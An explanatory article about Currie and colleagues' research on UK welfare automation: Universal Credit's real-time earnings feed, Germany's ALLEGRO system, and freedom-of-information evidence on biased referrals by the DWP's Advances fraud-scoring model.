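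Tess's employer failed to report her earnings one month and reported double the next. She contacted the company, the DWP and HMRC, but could not get her award recalculated. She received £100 from the DWP and also had to apply for an emergency grant. It was the third time an employer's mistake had reduced her Universal Credit. Amy was overpaid because her account showed no earnings for a month in which she had worked. She put the extra money aside in case she had to repay it, but never found out what had gone wrong.

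Corrections took around two months, during which the DWP would not accept a claimant's payslips and waited for the employer and HMRC to correct the feed. The regulations that the Court of Appeal quoted in 2020 allowed the department to disregard the feed when it was wrong and use whatever evidence it thought fit, so the refusal seems to have reflected departmental practice more than law. Claimants who reported an error also entered an internal dispute process that has no basis in legislation and no deadline. The usual legal route for challenging a benefit decision is a mandatory reconsideration, a formal request for the DWP to look at it again.

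Even correct payments caused anxiety when people could not predict them. Hannah, who worked part-time at a child contact centre, said of waiting to see each month's amount, "It's very difficult to manage life". Alex had £14.12 deducted every month and could not find out why, even from a Jobcentre adviser. Others taught themselves the rules from Facebook groups or used calculators on independent websites.

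Some participants preferred Universal Credit to the benefits it replaced. Pete thought the monthly calculation was "a great idea" compared with tax credits, for which he had to keep updating his estimates. The DWP had promised this advantage. For someone with steady monthly pay whose employer reports it accurately, the automatic feed removes that chore and a risk of debt.

Because the team recruited largely through charities, people in difficulty were probably more likely to take part than people whose payments arrived without trouble. All the participants lived in Scotland, most of them in Edinburgh. The study cannot show how often the feed is wrong, or whether claimants as a whole spend more time and money on Universal Credit than they did on the older benefits. The interviews are much stronger evidence of what happens after an error, because different participants described the same obstacles,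 which result from the rules. If the department wanted to dispute the findings, it could publish the number of wage errors and how long it takes to correct them.

Bennett and colleagues recommend a more detailed breakdown of each payment, staff with the knowledge and authority to correct mistakes, and a faster dispute process in which claimants can submit evidence of their earnings. They acknowledge that awards would still vary from month to month. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Automating Universal Credit research cited in major reports*, later reports critical of digital welfare, including one by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, cited the team's research.

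### Following claimants over time

In *Emotions and Dynamic Assemblages*, a paper for a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Currie and Podoletz (2023) draw on the experiences of the 25 people the team followed to argue that researchers need repeated interviews to understand automated decisions. By "assemblage" they mean a changing arrangement of software, other organisations, their data and the people affected. Repeated contact lets researchers record events and feelings before participants forget or reinterpret them, and see how those feelings affect what people do next.

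Tess's case shows why an audit of the software could miss the problem. An auditor who checked her award against the earnings in the feed might find the arithmetic correct in both months, and the employer had corrected the figures for tax purposes. Tess was harmed because her award fell when the double earnings appeared and she then gave up trying to correct it. An audit is still the better way to find out how many people this happens to, because that can't be estimated from 25 participants.

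A second paper, *Studying Lived Experience and Automated Systems* (Currie and Podoletz, 2023), says that long contact with participants also made the researchers examine their own position in relation to them. The team let each participant read and approve the quotations and descriptions in their case, which partly addressed the complaint made in Los Angeles that academics took people's stories and used them as they pleased.

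In *Automating Universal Credit* (2024), published in *First Monday*, Podoletz and Currie argue that the DWP governs claimants partly through time, because people have to fit their lives to the assessment period in return for their entitlement. When paydays set by employers or payment dates set by nurseries conflict with the assessment period, the claimant bears the loss. Podoletz and Currie call this "temporal punitiveness".

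The phrase describes the effect on claimants better than anyone's intention. Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, calls the double counting in the Johnson case an arbitrary consequence of the system's design. The phrase also needs some care when applied to four-weekly pay, because a claimant can lose most of one month's award and still receive the same total over the year. But for a household without savings, losing a month's rent money can lead to arrears and borrowing costs that the annual total does not show.

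Childcare was the other main example. Parents had to pay providers first and claim the money back. Bennett and colleagues left childcare out of their main findings because the government's 2023 budget promised help with the initial payment. That may have been too hopeful, since the Resolution Foundation's 2026 reform proposals still include support with upfront childcare costs.

### A comparison with Germany

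Currie had also studied a benefit system that automated the calculations but kept officials involved. *Surveillance, Discretion and Governance in Automated Welfare*, by Well, Currie and Stewart, examined ALLEGRO, the software that German job centres used from 2014 to calculate a means-tested unemployment benefit. The researchers read 30 legal and administrative documents and interviewed six people in 2019: two staff of the federal employment agency, a job centre employee, a business consultant and two claimants.

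Before the ALLEGRO software could calculate an award, a German case worker had to make several judgements, such as whether the applicant's home was larger than was appropriate under the rules and whether the person sharing it was a partner who ought to contribute. The case worker entered the answers and checked the resulting award, sometimes with a colleague, before the letter went out. Claimants could dispute the result in person. German law required this attention to individual circumstances. With Universal Credit, by contrast, the wage feed changes the payment without any official making a decision.

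Dealing with officials did not always help claimants. Well and colleagues interviewed two claimants, who said that documents had gone missing and that staff had pressed them not to apply for support they were entitled to. Staff could also cut a person's benefit by up to 100 percent for missing appointments or not applying for enough jobs. If customs officers suspected someone of undeclared work, they could ask whether that person was on benefits, and the job centre would then start calling them to interviews at short notice. The consultant considered this useful because people tended to give up the benefit after two or three calls.

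Six interviews are too few to show how job centres across Germany behaved, and the agency did not let Well and colleagues speak to its software developers, so they offer hypotheses for further research. But one working example is enough to show that a government can automate a complicated means test and still have a person check each award. The claimants' accounts also qualify the recommendation for more human contact in Universal Credit, because the value of that contact depends on whether staff are told to help people or to get them off the benefit. Unlike the fraud-detection models that Currie studied next, ALLEGRO did not rate claimants by comparing them with past cases.

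## Fraud algorithms and a public say over AI, 2023 to 2026

Currie had wanted for years to study how the DWP uses software to look for benefit fraud. People who knew the subject better said it couldn't be done, because almost no information was public and the department would refuse to talk for security reasons. Currie recalled this at an online event held by mySociety, which runs WhatDoTheyKnow, a website where anyone can send an FOI request to a British public body. The site publishes the replies, and Currie realised that those sent to other people might already contain much of the missing information.

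In *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (2025), Currie and Alli Spring, a colleague at Edinburgh, brought together 51 requests that people had sent to the DWP since 2018.

### The good faith mosaic

In FOI practice, the "mosaic effect" is the risk that a harmless piece of information becomes harmful when combined with other information. Currie and Spring called their method a "good faith mosaic" because they combined disclosures for the public's benefit. They searched WhatDoTheyKnow for requests to the DWP about fraud, using terms such as "algorithm", "machine learning" and "risk assessment". They downloaded the letters and attachments, put them in date order, and read them alongside the official reports, parliamentary records and news articles that the requesters had cited.

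Most requests followed a brief mention in an official publication, usually the DWP's annual accounts. The 2021–22 accounts, for example, were the first to mention a model that predicted fraud, and 12 requests came in the next eight months.

The DWP answered 7 of the 51 requests in full and 24 in part. It refused 16, and for the other 4 it said it did not hold the information. The requesters obtained 44 internal documents, many heavily redacted.

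Currie and Spring acknowledge that the collection leaves out all requests that reached the DWP by another route, such as private email. The share of refusals therefore can't be taken as the department's overall record. The documents are firmer evidence than the percentages, because an internal assessment of a fraud model shows that officials were working on that model, regardless of who requested the document.

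### How the DWP looks for fraud

The documents describe two main techniques. In data matching, software compares a claimant's records with records held elsewhere to find discrepancies. Between 2016 and 2018 the DWP signed agreements to use data from other sources, including Land Registry data on property, driver licensing data that help show who lives in a household, and student loan data. If a claimant reports living alone and another database suggests a partner at the same address, the software flags the mismatch for someone to check. The cause may be fraud or a mistake by the claimant or an official.

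Risk scoring can flag a claim that contains no discrepancy. Developers train a model on past cases with known outcomes, and it learns which combinations of details were more common in the fraudulent ones. It then rates new claims by how closely they resemble those fraudulent cases. An honest person can get a high score for having circumstances that fraudsters often invent.

Currie and Spring identified five such models:

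- The Advances Model scores requests for a Universal Credit advance, a loan that supports new claimants until their first payment.
- The Living Together Model was in a pilot phase.
- The Self-employed Earnings Model was also a pilot.
- The Housing Model was a third pilot.
- A fourth pilot model looked for undeclared capital, such as savings.

The DWP has used the Advances Model since May 2022. Before the pandemic, claimants had to meet staff in person to get an advance. When the department dropped those meetings, it came to suspect that many requests were fraudulent. The model now scores each request before the DWP pays it and refers high-scoring ones to a caseworker, who can approve the advance, refuse it or ask for more evidence.

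### Unequal answers to the same question

The DWP mostly justified its refusals by citing Section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects law enforcement. A requester who disagrees can ask the department for an internal review and then complain to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

Currie and Spring found that people who complained to the ICO got documents that others did not. The department refused to give two people the data protection impact assessment of the Advances Model, a document that organisations must prepare before using personal data in risky ways. Two others got it after complaining to the ICO. The department released one such assessment to three requesters and blacked out much less of it the third time. It also completed an analysis of the model's fairness in February 2024, refused two requests for it, then gave it to someone else that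 August.

In the talk for mySociety, Currie said that in all cases but one the DWP had released impact assessments only after a complaint to the ICO. Her claim goes further than the report, which lists several documents that the department released without a complaint, such as an assessment of data sharing with the driver licensing agency. In the early years, people who asked for a specific document also did better than people who asked general questions.

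A complaints process is meant to correct wrong refusals, but each correction in these cases still helped only the person who had the time and knowledge to complain. WhatDoTheyKnow reduces this unfairness by publishing what the DWP releases, but only for people who think to look there.

Currie and Spring recommend that the DWP publish the released documents, and others like them, in one place. They suggest the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard hub, the government's public register of the algorithmic tools it uses. They also want the DWP to explain its safeguards and to treat similar requests alike. In the talk, Currie added that the DWP should disclose every impact assessment and fairness analysis, with redactions if necessary.

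### Whom the Advances Model flags

The February 2024 analysis ran to 11 pages, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. DWP analysts found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, in whom the model referred and in how those referrals turned out. They did not examine race, sex, sexual orientation or religion. The department said that the results raised no immediate concern about discrimination, but Currie and Spring describe them as bias. The department's redactions hid which age groups and nationalities the model flagged more often, so outsiders could not judge how serious the disparities were.

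The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published much fuller results on 17 July 2025, the same month as Currie and Spring's report. Its *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers advances scored between April 2024 and March 2025. It compares groups by how often the model referred people and how often a caseworker then refused the advance, which the DWP counts as a correct referral. A figure of 1 means that a group was as likely as the comparison group to have that outcome.

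| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |
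| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

The model also referred people aged 66 or older 49 times as often as the comparison group, but this age group made up only 0.1 percent of the data.

The model failed most clearly with people aged 55 to 65. It referred them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, even though those referrals were much less likely to be correct. Claimants who reported an illness were less likely to be checked than those who did not.

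The result for nationality is harder to interpret. Referrals of UK and non-UK nationals were about equally likely to be correct, but the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often. Assuming that the caseworkers judged correctly, an honest non-UK national was also more than twice as likely to face a check as an honest UK national. Whether that is unfair depends on whether fairness means equal accuracy or an equal burden on honest people, which a better statistical test can't settle.

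The DWP found minimal concern about discrimination and considered it reasonable to keep using the model, but decided to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. Age was the only one of the nine characteristics protected by equality law that the department could measure, because too few of the people flagged had answered its optional equality questions.

The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens living in the UK, later examined the role of nationality. It reported in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that the department had satisfied it, partly with classified information, that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor, and it closed the case. This assurance does not explain the disparity, because a model without information about nationality can still flag more foreign nationals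 if their claims share other details with past fraud cases.

### The case for the model, and for secrecy

The DWP's main argument against disclosure is that fraudsters could use the information to avoid detection. It gave this reason even for withholding fairness results, as Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* recounts. The argument is persuasive for the details that raise a claimant's score but much weaker for referral rates by age group, and the department undermined it by publishing those rates in 2025.

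Its second argument is that a person always makes the decision. Caseworkers don't see the risk score or know that the model made the referral, and the department mixes in some low-risk requests so that they can't assume every case is suspicious. This is a sensible precaution against caseworkers deferring to a computer. Refused claimants can apply again, and the median delay for high-risk requests that caseworkers approved was one day. But human review comes after the model has chosen whom to check, so it can't correct an unequal choice.

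The Department for Work and Pensions also says that the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud as a control group (2.9 times in its assessment). The department did not publish the underlying rates, and without them it is hard to tell how much the model affects honest claimants. If caseworkers found fraud in 1 percent of the control group, they would find it in about 3 percent of the flagged requests, and about 97 of every 100 people flagged would be honest. If the control rate were 20 percent, most of the people flagged would be fraudsters.

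The direct savings are small. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to MPs, Schofield (2025), the department's most senior civil servant, put them at less than £5 million over three years, from around 7,000 requests that staff had rejected. The DWP says the model also helped to more than halve fraud in advances, but Schofield explained that the department has no programme of random checks to measure that fraud exactly. Its estimates were £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22, just before the model came into use, and £0 to £60 million for 2024–25. These ranges overlap, and the department had also introduced other controls, so nobody can say how much of any fall the model caused.

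Total Universal Credit overpayments are a much bigger problem, at £6.7 billion in 2025–26 according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). The auditors also found that the DWP had overpaid £62 million across several benefits because it failed to account for other benefits it was paying the same people. They thought better use of the department's own data could greatly reduce such errors. Simple data matching may therefore save more money than the Advances Model has, without rating anyone by their resemblance to past offenders.

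### Disclosure after the report

In October 2025 the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* credited the DWP with becoming more open about machine learning. The department still had only one model in use, with four others in development. The auditors concluded from the published figures that the model in use was over-referring non-UK nationals and people aged 45 and above.

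On 16 December 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) added the Advances Model to the government's register, as Currie and Spring had recommended. In the entry, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the DWP confirms that it built the model without outside contractors and that claimants can appeal against a refusal in the usual way. But it withheld 17 of the answers under Section 31, including how many requests the model scores, what data its developers trained it on and the model's name. As with the Los Angeles data portal, the publisher decides what to leave out, so anyone who wants more than basic facts still has to make an FOI request.

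The next disputes are likely to be about Targeted Case Reviews, a programme in which thousands of staff check existing Universal Credit claims. In 2023 the DWP told a requester that it used automation to select these claims but no machine learning. According to the National Audit Office, staff found errors in 20 percent of the claims they reviewed in 2024–25. The DWP had expected 24 percent, so it has a reason to want better targeting. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the DWP was testing an AI model to select claims for review and had said that staff would make all the decisions.

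MPs have also struggled to get figures. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals the department had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and it included none of the figures. This can be true while the Advances Model is running, because the model sends requests to a caseworker, not a fraud investigator. Currie and Spring had complained about this kind of difficulty. They found that the department's letters used terms such as "data matching", "machine learning" and "AI" interchangeably and without defining them.

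### Campaigners and academics

Big Brother Watch used the FOI study extensively in its report *Suspicion by Design*. According to the University of Edinburgh, Currie and Spring had developed the study with the group for that purpose. In a report on how digital social security harms human rights, Amnesty International quoted Podoletz and Currie's article on how Universal Credit governs claimants through time.

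Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* says that the Advances Model profiled around a million people in a year, and calls on the government to stop using any tool with unexplained bias. The group's description of the model as "riddled with" bias is stronger than the published figures support. The group treats nationality, relationship status and reported illness as stand-ins for ethnicity, marital status and disability, although the DWP says they can't be used that way, and the figures for illness and couples show fewer referrals. The results for older claimants and foreign nationals are a better basis for its demand. The two reports share research, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

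In the mySociety talk, Currie said that civil society was "way ahead of us researchers" in exposing these systems, and mentioned CPAG's court cases and the Public Law Project's online register of government algorithms. Currie also told the University of Edinburgh that such groups had been "the hardest hitting and nimblest" at holding the DWP to account. The FOI study supports this view, since its evidence came from requests that other people had persistently pursued. Academics contributed by reading the requests as a set, which revealed the unequal treatment.

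This relationship is more comfortable than the one organisers criticised after the Los Angeles hackathon. Currie and Spring gathered their evidence without taking up anyone's time, and a campaign group got material it could use immediately. The requesters' complaints to the ICO also fit the agonistic use of data that Currie and Crooks had defended.

### A public say

Currie and Gorton also studied benefit recipients' attitudes to data sharing, which data matching depends on. Currie, Hemment and others looked at how art can help the public understand AI.

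A third project, with Collier and Catanzariti, dealt with generative AI and the Scottish Parliament. Currie pointed out in the mySociety talk that the DWP's fraud tools are an older and simpler kind of machine learning. But government policy was increasingly pressing public bodies to experiment with generative systems, and Currie expected the argument over transparency to turn to these next.

In March 2026 the Data and AI Exchange proposed a standing citizens' assembly, a permanent forum where members of the public consider issues and make recommendations. The proposal was not Currie's own. Crooks and Currie's doubts about consensus apply to such an assembly because it is deliberative. However, it would let people discuss a system before a department starts using it, whereas FOI requests to the DWP were mostly about tools it was already using or testing. In June 2026 Currie said that people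 want a say in governing AI.
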